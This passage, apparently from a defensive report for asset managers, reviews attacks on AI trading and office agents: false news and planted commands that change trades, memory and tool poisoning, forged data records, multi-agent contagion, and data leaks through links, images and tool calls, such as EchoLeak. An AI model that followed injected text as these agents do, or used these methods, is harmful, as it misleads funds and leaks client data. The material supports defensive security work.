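where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the decision changed and 0 if it didn't. In the main test, R was 10. Suppose the agent would normally hold on Netflix. With a false report in its news, it decides to sell in six runs, to buy in one and to hold in three. Seven decisions changed, so the rate is 7/10, or 70%. The purchase counts as a success even if the attacker wanted a sale. A change in the number of shares also counts, though 95% of the successes were changes of action. In 150 control runs with no planted text, no decision changed.

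| Planted text | Example | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated fact | An overnight arrest of the chief executive | 79.1% |
| Fake indicators | Invented technical readings that favour a purchase | 64.8% |
| Fake agreement | Several supposed sources with the same conclusion | 61.6% |
| Selective evidence | A few favourable facts, with a request to consider only those | 52.5% |
| Mood | A claim that opinion has turned against the stock | 50.7% |
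| **All false information** | | **61.7%** |
| **Planted commands** | An order to ignore the trading rules | **13.8%** |

Two false reports, the arrest and the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue, changed the decision in every run on all 15 stocks. Each was about 30 words long, and Wang and Saxena wrote them without testing them on the agent first. The arrest report still worked when they surrounded it with up to 240 other headlines. However, those headlines were general market commentary repeated from a pool of 12, and none contradicted the report.

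When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest report, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Adding a phrase such as "unconfirmed reports suggest" cut success rates by 60% to 80%. They conclude that the agent responds to outward signs of credibility, which anyone can type. That is plausible, but the test used only one stock per report and five runs per wording, so the fall to zero is much less secure than the main results.

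The effect also depended on what the agent had planned to do. Fake indicators changed 91% of planned holds but only 12% of planned purchases, because real indicators in the same prompt already supported buying. Fabricated facts changed decisions in both situations and reversed every planned purchase.

In a further test with reports modelled on real market events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the report implied. Good news worked better than bad, with a false report of strong earnings succeeding 71% of the time and one of weak earnings 22%, probably because the agent had no shares to sell. This difference would suit an attacker who has already bought shares in a small company and wants the fund to push up the price.

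The study provides little evidence about stocks that a fund already owns. When Wang and Saxena gave the agent an existing position, it planned to sell the shares anyway, so bad news couldn't change its decision and the attack's measured success rate was 0%. They do not call this resistance. A pension fund's manager may hold a stock for years, and the obvious danger for that manager is a false report that prompts a sale.

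### How far to trust the 62% and the 14%

False information succeeded more than four times as often as planted commands on the same agent and the same stocks. The gap depends heavily on the kind of agent. This one had no tools and could only return a decision about one stock, so no command could make it forward an email or stage an order. A quarter of the command tests tried to misuse tools the agent didn't have. Excluding those tests, Wang and Saxena report a success rate of 16.2% for commands.

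The commands were also crude. They were not disguised as routine work, a tactic that succeeded against newer models in the LivePI tests. The 14% figure is therefore not evidence that planted commands are harmless to an agent that can reach an OMS.

The measure is harsh on agents that read news, because an agent would have been right to change its decision if police really had arrested the chief executive. The agent sees the same words whether the report is true or false, so it would also react about 62% of the time if these reports were true. Its failing is that it acts without checking the report, though it had no tools to check with. An institutional agent that can search a newswire may do better if its designers make it search before it decides.

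Wang and Saxena labeled the planted text as adversarial, which probably weakened the attacks. They repeated some of the false reports as ordinary headlines, without the label, on four models and three stocks. The success rate rose from 0% to 46% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 34% to 60% against GPT-4o-mini, but hardly changed against the other two models. They didn't repeat the planted commands without the label, so the size of the gap between commands and false reports under realistic conditions is unknown.

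The two categories also overlap, because the "selective evidence" texts contain an instruction to consider only certain facts. Leaving them out would raise the average for false information slightly, to 64%, so the overlap doesn't explain the result.

A firm should still take the main finding seriously, because the injection rates that AI companies publish measure resistance to commands. A model can score very well on those tests and still treat well-written false headlines as true.

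### Larger models and teams of agents

A more capable model can detect some contradictions between false news and the rest of its prompt. In a smaller test on five stocks, fake indicators and fake agreement never worked against GPT-4o, a larger model from the same family, because the prompt also contained the real indicators. Fabricated facts still worked 93% of the time. If the news reports an arrest that never happened, nothing in the prompt contradicts it, so more reasoning about the prompt won't expose it.

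GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, did no better overall than GPT-4o (45% compared with 44%). It didn't act on the arrest report for two stocks where it had no position, but often did in other cases. The fake indicators misled it 60% of the time, but that figure comes from 15 runs, so the difference from GPT-4o may be due to chance. Wang and Saxena didn't test the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

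When a trading system divides the work among several agents, their arrangement can greatly affect how often it fails. Wang and Saxena compared a single agent with three arrangements of several agents on eight stocks, using one text for each technique. The single agent failed 75% of the time in this test. A chain in which a news analyst reported to a risk evaluator, who reported to a trader, failed 28% of the time. The most resistant arrangement failed 9% of the time. In it, three analysts separately considered the company's finances, its price pattern and market sentiment, and an aggregator combined their views for the trader. When three analysts debated for two rounds before the trader acted, the system failed 74% of the time, because the discussion turned the false report into an apparent consensus.

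The false story remained in the agents' messages every time, even when the system included an aggregator. The trader received a hedged summary and chose not to act on it. The experiment doesn't show whether the same trader would also fail to act on news of a real arrest. On the ordinary news in the test, the system traded as often as the single agent did, but both would have traded only one stock in eight. A firm considering this design should test it on true reports of sudden events before treating the 9% as evidence of protection.

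### Changed decisions and lost money

A manipulated trade doesn't always cost the victim money, because the result depends on how prices move afterwards. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of daily false good news about six stocks, aimed at an agent with $10,000 of its own and another $10,000 in borrowing. The agent ended $1,309 better off on average than without the attack, mostly because Micron's shares rose. A campaign of false bad news cost it $309 on average.

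*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a more elaborate attack. The system makes small changes to real financial news, keeps the versions that are hard to detect, and learns from the agent's reactions. Over 60 days of Bitcoin trading, it changed 16 of 60 decisions (26.67%). When the agent also received a summary of past price patterns, that fell to 11. The attack barely changed the agent's return, which was 23.50% without it and 22.27% with it, and three simpler attacks raised the return. The attacker could also alter the agent's prompt, for example to make it overconfident, which somebody posting on X could not do. The lower success rate therefore doesn't show that Bitcoin agents are safer.

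Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) report much larger losses in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*. They built a conventional trading program that combines a price forecast with a language model's reading of the day's headlines. It trades ten large American stocks with $1 million. The attacker edits one day's headlines about one stock in a way that people can't see.

The first edit replaces letters in the company's name with Cyrillic letters that look identical. Software processes the altered name as a different string of characters, so it may fail to link the headline to the stock and miss the news. The second edit adds a clause about losses and layoffs and hides it from readers with web page code. The clause contains false information but no instruction, so this edit combines information injection with the hidden text described in the previous section.

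Without an attack, the program returned 19.22% over 14 months. When it used FinBERT, a small model specialised in financial text, the Cyrillic letters made it miss 99% of the edited headlines. A single day's attack with these letters lowered the final return by 3.67 percentage points on average, or about $37,000. The hidden clause lowered it by 3.18 points. The worst case, an attack on Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024, lowered the return by 17.7 points and left almost no profit. The paper's abstract describes this as a loss of annual return, but the figure covers the full 14 months.

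These averages are surprisingly high for one day's headlines about one stock out of ten. They suggest that the simulated portfolio is very sensitive to small changes, because one changed trade alters the cash available for every later trade. An attack on Nvidia's headlines a day after the worst case raised the return by 4.58 points. The direction of the average effect is believable, but a real fund with limits on each position would probably see a smaller effect.

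Rizvani and colleagues then tried other models, nine according to the abstract but ten according to the results. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, often recognised the Cyrillic letters, and its return changed by only 0.5 points on average. Models specialised in finance lost the most when attacked, although they earned the most otherwise.

Ordinary software can remove these edits, unlike a fabricated report of an arrest. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a filter that converts the Cyrillic letters back in less than a tenth of a second per headline. It stopped their own attack every time, though other lookalike characters would get past it. They also checked four popular programs for collecting web pages. Only one removed hidden text and none corrected the letters by default, so a firm that collects its own news has to add this step.

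### Checking a report before acting on it

A filter that examines only the text cannot reliably catch a convincing fabrication. "Police arrested the chief executive" has the same wording whether it is true or false, so a filter strict enough to block the false report will also block the true one. The check has to use information from outside the text, such as where the report came from or whether anyone else can confirm it.

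Checking an article's publisher works only if an attacker can't forge the publisher's name. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, planted invented articles in a large collection of news that small language models used to forecast events. Of the forecasts that could be moved across 50%, five articles per question moved 74%. The publisher's name had no effect on the models' forecasts. A separate program that accepted only the 2,000 most frequent publishers reduced the rate to 14%, about the level of random variation. When the same articles carried an accepted publisher's name, the rate rose to 77%.

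The two experiments changed different things, which may explain why a named source affected the trading agent when the publisher did not affect the models. Lu and Zhang changed a label on a long, detailed article, whereas Wang and Saxena removed words from a claim of about 30 words. Neither experiment gives a reason to let the model decide whether a source is genuine. The program that fetches the news should do that by accepting items only over an authenticated connection to the publisher, and it should store the record of origin (the provenance) with each item.

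Authentication would not have stopped the 2013 hoax, because the tweet came from the AP's real account. A second, independent source would have helped, but independence is hard to establish. On 7 April 2025, a false report spread that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traces it to one person's apparent misreading of an interview, so nobody seems to have planned it. The earliest post that Euronews (2025) found came from an X account with about 800 followers. A larger account then repeated the claim and cited Reuters.

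According to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, a CNBC presenter read the headline on air at about 10:15 a.m., and the network put it in an on-screen banner at 10:18 after an employee wrongly believed that colleagues had confirmed it. Reuters published the story at 10:20, citing CNBC. NPR (2025) reports that the stock market swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18.

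An agent that required two professional news organisations to report a story would have accepted this one at 10:20. Requiring more sources would not have helped, since they all seem to go back to the same mistake. A useful check would establish whether each outlet had confirmed the story itself, and would count CNBC and a Reuters story attributed to CNBC as one source. Checking against the market price would also have failed, because the false report had moved the price, which seemed to confirm the report.

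Lu and Zhang measured a version of this problem by having the model make a separate forecast from each article and taking the median as the final forecast. One false article had almost no effect. But an attacker who can publish one article can usually publish five, and five moved 52% of the final forecasts because they outnumbered the genuine articles.

The safest way to confirm a report is through a source with direct knowledge, such as the company, a regulator or a court, but this takes time. In 2013, a ten-minute wait would have been long enough for the AP's warning to appear. In 2025, CNBC corrected its report on air within about 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact. Wang and Saxena see such delays as a serious drawback, because an advantage from news can disappear within seconds or minutes. They expect firms to begin with measures that add less delay, such as limiting how far one unconfirmed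 report can change a position.

Waiting ten minutes before acting on a report costs a large fund relatively little. Suppose the arrest is real and the example fund wants to sell the 400,000 shares it bought at $50. If it spreads the sale over two trading days, or 780 minutes, it would sell about 5,100 shares, worth about $256,000, in the first ten minutes. If the price falls by 4% in that time, waiting costs at most about $10,000, or about $50,000 if the fund sells five times as fast. Acting on a false report could easily cost more, since the fund would be selling a $20 million position at depressed prices and might have to buy it back after the correction. A trader whose whole strategy is to be first with the news stands to lose more by waiting and may reasonably decide not to.

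### Licensed feeds and human managers

Most asset managers don't feed raw social media posts to their trading systems. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 finance professionals, 12 of them from asset management, and 16 of the 27 said that data providers such as Bloomberg prepare the news for their models. The attacker in *Fake News, Real Crashes* can only post online, and so can't directly reach an agent that reads only a licensed feed. The agent loses this substantial protection if it can also search the open web.

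A licensed feed can still carry false news, as Reuters did in 2025, so the firm should ask its provider what checks each item has passed. Rizvani and colleagues recommend that providers record the source and retrieval time of every headline, and keep both the page's original code and the page as a reader would see it. With that record, the agent's software could hold back any report based on another outlet's story until somebody confirms it.

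A portfolio manager who makes the final decision can hesitate, call the company or notice that the story makes no sense, but often sees only the agent's summary. If the agent drops "CNBC reports, unconfirmed" from the original and writes only "the chief executive was arrested", it removes the words that would have made a careful person check. Each important claim in a summary should include its source, its time and whether anyone has confirmed it. Ordinary software should copy the source and time from the feed so that the model cannot leave them out.

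People are also better able to question a dramatic report than a dull one. An attacker who knows that managers will check a report of an arrest could instead change the engineering company's order backlog in a research note by 8%, much as AutoRedTrader alters figures in real news. No other outlet would report a correction, and the manager would have little reason to look for one. The agent could catch some of these changes by comparing the figure with the company's own filing, if it gets the filing directly from the regulator and not from the note.

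## Corrupted positions, tools and memory

An agent that reads only accurate news can still place a wrong order if its record of the fund's holdings is false. A language model does not retain information between tasks by itself, so it relies on what the surrounding software supplies, including tool results, tool descriptions and notes it saved earlier. An accidental error or an attacker's change in any of these can alter a trade.

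### A sale that happens twice

By Thursday, the example fund owns 600,000 shares of the engineering company, worth $30 million, or 3% of the fund. The company announces, truthfully, that it has lost a large contract, and the manager decides to cut the stake to 2%. The agent saves a note of the current holding and stages a sale of 200,000 shares. The trader releases the order, and the broker fills it before lunch.

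In the afternoon, the manager asks the agent to make sure the fund is at its 2% target. The agent reads its own note, which still shows 600,000 shares, and stages another sale of 200,000. The ticket matches the manager's decision, so the trader has little reason to question it. It also passes the compliance check, because the fund owns 400,000 shares and may sell half of them. If each trade moves the average price 0.5% against the fund, the mistaken sale and the purchase that reverses it cost a total of about $100,000.

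A rule against selling shares the fund doesn't own wouldn't stop this mistake until an order exceeded the fund's holding. By then, the agent could have made the mistake twice and sold $20 million of shares that the manager wanted to keep.

To prevent this, software should reread the position from the system of record just before staging an order and calculate the quantity itself:

q = T − (P + O)

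T is the number of shares the fund should own, P is the number it owns now, and O is the net quantity in its open orders, with sales counted as negative. Before the first sell order, q is 400,000 − 600,000 = −200,000, which means a sale of 200,000 shares. While that order is open, P + O is 400,000 and q is zero. After the broker fills it, P is 400,000, O is zero and q is still zero.

Software that reads only P would repeat the sale while the first order was open. Software that reads both P and O has to read them at the same moment. If it reads P just before the fill and O just after, it gets 600,000 and zero, and sells again. The formula also needs a target, which an instruction to "sell 200,000 shares" doesn't provide. Such an instruction looks just as valid the second time, so each one should carry a unique identifier that lets the OMS reject a repeat.

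These steps keep the agent's old note from affecting the size of the order, but they fail if the program that reports the position is wrong.

### TradeTrap's false holdings

In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested that failure and others on two kinds of trading agent. In an "adaptive" agent, the model chooses which tools to use and when. A "procedural" agent goes through fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution. Yan and colleagues divide both kinds into four components (market intelligence, strategy formulation, portfolio and ledger handling, and trade execution) and report attacks on all but trade execution.

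Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100 index in a replay of one October's prices, without trading costs. The researchers ran one attack at a time. The table shows the returns for the month.

| Attack | Adaptive, clean | Adaptive, attacked | Procedural, clean | Procedural, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news | 11.59% | 5.26% | none given | 5.83% |
| Reversed signals in the agent's prompts | 7.81% | 0.89% | 0.91% | 0.57% |
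| False trades in saved position files | 7.81% | 1.88% | 0.99% | −0.17% |
| False holdings at every reading | 7.81% | 9.83% | 0.91% | −61.02% |

For the attack in the bottom row, Yan and colleagues altered the program the agent uses to read its positions and kept the true positions in a separate log. The adaptive agent always saw a holding of zero in the chosen stock, so it kept buying. Its return rose because the stock rose, but its largest position reached 63% of the portfolio, compared with 39% in the clean run.

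The procedural agent always saw shares to sell. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and loses money if the price rises. The agent's positions grew to an average of about 6.5 times its capital in a rising market, and the account ended at about $1,900.

A fund that isn't allowed to sell short wouldn't lose 61% this way, because its OMS would reject sell orders once the shares ran out. But the agent would still sell repeatedly until then. Comparing the position the agent read with the separate log would have exposed the false holding at the first decision, so an institution should make that comparison through a connection the agent's tools don't use.

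Another test produced a mistake similar to the example fund's. Yan and colleagues replaced the agent's data tools with a false MCP server, which reported a crash in Microsoft and Apple shares and then a rebound. The agent bought both, sold everything the next day, and on the third day acted as though it still had nine Apple shares. The attack had changed prices and news but left the trading tool working, so the error about the completed sale apparently came from the model itself, though this is a single case.

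These attacks require very different levels of access. Anyone can try to spread false news, but for the prompt attack, Yan and colleagues edited the agents' prompts, including the adaptive agent's main instructions. The adaptive agent then made 391 trades, compared with 47 in the clean run, and at one point held almost all its money in one stock. An attacker who can make such edits already controls how the firm configures its agent, which is far more access than planting a document requires. Changing position files or the program that reads them also requires access inside the firm or one of its suppliers.

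*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from March 2025 that someone entered fraudulent prompts through the dashboard of AIXBT, a cryptocurrency agent, and that the agent then transferred 55.5 ether from a wallet.

The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight because Yan and colleagues report one figure per condition over a single month, and the procedural agent's clean return is 0.91% in some tests and 0.99% in another.

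### False notes that last

The note about 600,000 shares was true when the agent saved it, but an attacker can also get the agent to save a false one. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) defines this attack, known as memory poisoning, as writing information into memory that the agent later treats as authoritative when it decides what it is allowed to do. For example, an email might claim that the investment committee has raised the limit on small companies. If the agent saves that as a fact about the fund, it may apply the false limit weeks later, when the email is no longer in front of the model or anyone checking its work.

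An attacker may not need direct access to an agent's memory to corrupt it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which someone only asks the agent questions. The questions lead the agent to store misleading examples of reasoning, which it retrieves later when another user makes a request. MINJA got its records into memory 98.2% of the time and produced the intended harm 76.8% of the time on average. AgentPoison, which alters stored entries directly, succeeded 62.6% of the time with less than 0.1% of the entries poisoned.

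Neither study is about trading. MINJA also requires the attacker and the victim to use the same memory, so an asset manager is exposed to it mainly through insiders and any agent that clients can question. A firm can avoid much of the problem by keeping positions, limits and approvals out of the agent's memory, since its other systems already record them. Any other notes the agent stores should carry their source and date.

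### Forged authors and record numbers

A tool usually returns data as records with labelled fields. In an email record, the mail system fills in the sender and message number, while the sender writes the body. The agent's designers may trust the sender field and tell the agent to act only on emails from the portfolio manager.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found a way around this. The attacker writes text in the body that looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with the manager's name as its sender. Ordinary software still sees one email from a stranger, but the model may see two, one of them from the manager. Choi and colleagues call this agent data injection. They divide an agent's data into a trusted part, D_T, and an untrusted part, D_U. If I is the user's instruction and D_A is the attacker's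 text, a successful attack has this effect:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U + D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T + D_A, D_U))

The model responds to text in the untrusted part almost as if it were in the trusted part. The agent still carries out the user's unchanged instruction, but with the attacker's data.

The forged punctuation can work even when it is inexact. Databases and browsers follow strict rules about which characters end a field, so developers can neutralise those characters, but a language model only estimates where a field ends. With GPT-5.2, the attack worked 41.8% of the time when the software had marked the forged quotation marks as plain text, and 38.8% of the time when dollar signs replaced them.

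Choi and colleagues tested six models on 157 cases involving calendars, shared files, emails, web pages and similar data. The models had to find a particular value, such as who wrote a comment, or work something out from a whole list, such as the number of events. The table refers to JSON, a common format for the data that tools return.

| Model | Attack success, JSON records | Attack success, web pages |
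|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Even without an attack, the models answered only 81% to 85% of the JSON questions correctly, which is a good reason not to let a model read positions from raw records.

The attack also worked on real products. A false product review led Claude in Chrome and two other browser agents to click a button the attacker chose. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ran a stranger's command after a forged record attributed it to a project's maintainer. They asked the user for approval first, but their explanation repeated the false attribution. A trading agent could likewise ask a trader to release an order "requested by the portfolio manager" when the request came from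 someone else.

To test defences, Choi and colleagues added 108 of these attacks to the AgentDojo benchmark and ran them on an agent using GPT-5.2. Without extra defences, planted instructions worked 0.2% of the time, while forged data worked 49.1% of the time.

| Added defence | Forged-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Filter on incoming text | 50.0% |
| Second model that checks the agent's actions | 45.4% |
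| Plan made before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% |
| Separate model for reading untrusted data | 25.0% |
| Rules on tool calls | 22.2% |
| Strict tracking of where each value came from | 0.0% |

The filter detected none of the 108 attacks because they contained no commands. Strict tracking stopped them all, but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. With random suffixes, the agent completed 83.3%. The suffixes work because an attacker can't predict the name of the genuine field. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent that labels page elements in a similar way, resisted the attack on clicks.

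The suffixes failed when the attacker added a false transaction to a list and the user asked for the total. The agent counted the false transaction even though its field names lacked the right suffix. The same failure could make the example fund repeat its sale. Suppose the free-text comment on a broker's message contains what looks like a separate record cancelling Thursday's sale. An agent that adds up the trades itself gets 600,000 shares again, whereas ordinary software treats the comment as text and gets 400,000.

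An attacker would need to control that comment and know the data format. Choi and colleagues learned the formats of several products by running them on their own computers. The formats of an institutional OMS are harder to obtain, though the vendor's clients and former employees may have seen them. The tested models date from 2025. Developers now publish low success rates for planted instructions, but those rates don't measure whether newer models resist forged data.

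### Poisoned tool descriptions

The model also reads the tool descriptions that each MCP server publishes. On 1 April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* disclosed that an attacker could hide instructions in these descriptions, an attack it called tool poisoning. According to Invariant Labs, the attack could make an agent leak private data or take unauthorised actions, and it affected Anthropic, OpenAI and the coding program Cursor, among others. Users normally see only a tool's name or a short summary, so they can approve a tool without seeing the hidden instructions.

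A poisoned tool may cause harm even if the agent never uses it. *SEAL* (2026) describes earlier research in which one tool's description led the agent to misuse other, legitimate tools. At the example fund, the description of a market-calendar tool could change how the agent uses the tool that stages orders. The log would then contain a normal call to the order tool and no call to the calendar tool.

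The tool's owner can change its description after approval, so approving it once is not enough. Willison warns about this, and also that a malicious server can interfere with calls to a trusted one when both connect to the same agent. A firm can store a copy of each description it has reviewed and have ordinary software disable the tool if its description changes.

A June 2025 revision of MCP expanded the protocol's security guidance and tightened the rules on access tokens to stop a malicious server from obtaining a token meant for another. These rules help establish which server an agent is talking to, but not whether the server's descriptions are honest. The protocol largely leaves it to the agent's software to show those descriptions to users.

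It is still unclear how often this happens outside experiments. *SEAL* notes that many studies use conspicuous attacks and leave open how serious the threat is in realistic settings. An asset manager that connects only to a few vetted suppliers faces less risk than a programmer who installs tools from strangers, but an attacker who breaks into one of those suppliers could reach many managers.

### Passing a false signal from agent to agent

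Some trading systems give the roles of analyst, risk manager and trader to separate agents, so one agent's output becomes another's evidence. Wang and Saxena found that the arrangement of agents greatly affected how often false news changed a trade. Two later studies measured how a false signal travels, and their results support different design choices.

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, gave three analysts the company's finances, the news and social media posts. A coordinator combined their reports, and a risk controller and an executor handled the trade. The researchers planted negative posts about Apple and replayed November 2021 with GPT-4o-mini. They measured the average change in each agent's forecast:

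Shift = (1/T) × Σₜ (forecast with attack − forecast without attack)

When 75% of the posts were false, the social media analyst's forecast shifted by −1.41 and the coordinator's by −0.59, so about 42% of the shift reached the coordinator. The attack lowered the month's return by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 5.4 points for a single agent that read everything itself.

Adding coordinators helped. In the best design, three coordinators each compared a different pair of sources, and a fourth combined their views. Its return changed by between +0.1 and −1.1 points across all levels of poisoning. In a repeat with a small Qwen model, the single agent was again the weakest. Sua and colleagues conclude that extra coordination can make a system more robust. They tested one stock over one month, with false information only in the social media posts. They also tried posts that were randomly positive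 or negative, which did not reduce the original design's returns, but they compared the designs using only negative posts.

Na and colleagues tested attacks in both directions on Bitcoin and four large technology stocks in the first quarter of 2026. They counted only days when the system would not otherwise have made the decision the attacker wanted. With GPT-4.1, they compared a majority vote among three analysts with a central agent that weighed the same analysts' reports, and also tested two other designs. They corrupted one analyst in each test.

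| Corrupted analyst | Aim: sell, vote | Aim: sell, central agent | Aim: buy, vote | Aim: buy, central agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, with false articles | 0.7% | 5.6% | 44.2% | 23.6% |
| Social media, with planted commands | 1.6% | 21.0% | 51.2% | 33.2% |
| Market data, with an altered objective | 0.3% | 55.7% | 9.5% | 61.6% |

Voting protected very well against false signals to sell, but poorly against false signals to buy when the attack came through news or social media. On 44.6% of the days that counted in the buying tests, at least one honest analyst already favoured buying, so the corrupted analyst cast the deciding vote. Results with a larger Qwen model were less consistent. When false articles were used to try to cause a sale, the central agent failed 16.7% of the time, compared with 29.0% for a design in which analysts revised their reports after reading each other's.

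Na and colleagues conclude that no design is inherently robust. Their results agree with those of Sua and colleagues in one respect, because every multi-agent design did better than a single agent on the buying attacks they compared. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the direction of the attack. Sua and colleagues compared their designs only under bad news, and Na and colleagues also found that voting protected well in that case with GPT-4.1. An attacker who wants to push up a small company's share price needs agents to buy, so the weaker results on buying attacks matter more for that threat.

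The studies also differ in which agents they corrupted. Na and colleagues attacked each role in turn in a fuller system with GPT-4.1. Giving false articles to the news analyst worked about 20% of the time. Adding instructions to the risk manager's input to suspend its controls worked 95.5% of the time for sales and 98.9% for purchases. The risk manager also made the final decision, so nothing after it could correct the error. This attack requires access inside the system. It usually changed the decision, but the typical successful attack left the simulated portfolio's final value unchanged.

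In an asset manager's order management system, ordinary software runs the compliance check, so a paragraph claiming special authority cannot change the result. If the firm let an AI risk agent release staged orders or waive a failed check, it would introduce the weakness that Na and colleagues found.

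## Leaks of holdings, pending orders and client data

Even with all its trading permissions switched off, the example fund's agent could reveal a pending order to someone who then buys first.

### What a leaked order is worth

Suppose the fund plans to buy $50 million of a stock that trades $250 million a day, so the order equals 20% of daily volume. The stock's daily volatility is 2%. Researchers who study trading costs use a simple rule for how far a large order moves the price on average:

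I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

Here, I is the price change, σ the daily volatility, Q the order size, V the daily volume and Y a constant close to 1. With Y = 1, the fund's order pushes the price up by 2% × √0.2, or about 0.9%.

According to *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026), the price also follows a square-root curve while the order is under way, so it rises fastest at the start. On average the fund pays two-thirds of the full rise, or 0.6%, which adds about $298,000 to the cost of the purchase.

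A thief who has seen the order can buy shares before the fund does and sell them to it at a higher price. Suppose the thief buys $10 million of the stock just before the fund starts, at an average of 0.27% above the starting price, and sells those shares to the fund at the end of its purchase, at 0.89% above. The thief makes about $63,000, and the fund's costs rise by the same amount. This ignores trading fees and assumes that the price rise depends on the total bought, whoever is buying. *Co-impact* (2018), a study of institutions trading the same stock at once, supports that assumption. A thief who bought the whole $50 million first could make up to $149,000, but the fund might reach its price limit and stop buying, leaving the thief with the shares.

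*The "double" square-root law* (2025) presents evidence from the Tokyo Stock Exchange that price impact is mechanical, meaning that the trading itself moves the price. If so, a thief could profit from a fund's pending orders without knowing why the manager wants the stock, even if the investment idea is bad.

*Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) provides the best support for the square root. It covers every account trading liquid stocks in Tokyo over almost eight years and reports an average exponent of 0.489, which matches one half within the method's error. The constant Y is less settled, averaging 0.842 when trades are grouped by stock and 1.501 when they are grouped by trader. These values would put the impact of the fund's order at about 0.75% and 1.3%, respectively.

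The 0.9% is best read as a rough guide, partly because the order in the example is large for the square-root rule. Bouchaud and his colleagues, who work at the hedge fund Capital Fund Management, say that researchers typically observe the rule for orders of up to about 10% of daily volume, half the size of this one. *Co-impact* gives a range of roughly 0.1% to 10% and finds different behaviour outside it. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) adds that the trader must execute the order neither very quickly nor very slowly for the rule to hold. Under the square-root rule, buying more slowly doesn't reduce the impact, but *Beyond the square root* (2014) finds that impact depends logarithmically on both the order's size and its share of trading while it is being executed.

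The expected gain of 0.63% is also an average, and the stock's ordinary movements are larger. If the thief holds the shares for a day and daily price changes follow a normal distribution, a single trade makes money only about 62% of the time. Over 25 such trades, the thief comes out ahead about 94% of the time. A continuing leak is therefore worth much more than one stolen order, and an agent that reads the pending orders every morning could be the source of such a leak.

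### What an outsider needs

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: the agent can read private data, it reads text that an attacker can influence, and it can send information out. If any one is missing, an outsider can't steal data this way.

An asset manager also holds private data outside its order management system (OMS). Staff export holdings to spreadsheets, discuss orders by email and save client reports in shared folders. An AI office assistant with no connection to the trading systems may therefore have access to a good deal of information about the fund's plans. Hostile text can arrive in any email, document or data field that the assistant reads.

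The way out is the easiest condition to overlook, because it need not be a feature that anyone designed for sending data.

| Way out | How the data leaves | Does a person have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The agent puts the data in a message or attachment | Not if the agent can send by itself |
| Link | The agent writes the data into a web address, which reaches the attacker's server when someone opens it | Yes, with one click |
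| Image loaded from the web | The agent writes the data into the image's address, and the browser requests it automatically | No |
| Search query | The agent includes the data in its search terms, which go to whoever runs the search service | No |
| Call to an outside tool | The agent passes the data as a value to another company's software | No |

Search queries are less useful to most attackers than the other routes, because the attacker has to control the search service or see its records. Web addresses are the most convenient route, because a stock's name, the word "buy" and a quantity fit easily into one, and a request that short looks like any other.

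Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated a leak through a tool call on an investment assistant it built for testing. The assistant could look up news, show a user's portfolio and trade shares. A compromised web page contained instructions to open a second page and include a summary of the user's conversation in its address. The assistant followed them using its web reader, which sent the summary to the attacker. Unit 42 assumed that the attacker knew the web reader's name and how to call it, and it doesn't report how often the attack worked. An asset manager could easily misclassify a web reader as read-only because it seems only to bring information in.

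Firms can also create the combination by accident. One supplier's tool reads the holdings, another's reads the web, and each is acceptable by itself. Willison points out that MCP encourages people to mix tools from different sources, and that no single supplier can protect people who do this.

### Two leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim found that an outsider could extract data from it by sending one email, an attack they named EchoLeak. Their account is *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

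The email's instructions were worded as if for its human recipient, so Microsoft's injection filter let them through. The email also covered several ordinary office subjects, such as leave of absence, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. When an employee asked about one of these subjects, Copilot read the email along with the firm's internal material. It then followed the email's instructions and wrote the most sensitive information it could find into an image's address.

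Two further protections failed to stop the leak. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other addresses on request. The service passed the data on to the researchers' server. The employee had not clicked on anything, and the email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it.

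*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) notes that Copilot couldn't send email by itself. A firm that checked only the list of actions Copilot could take might have concluded that data couldn't leak through it.

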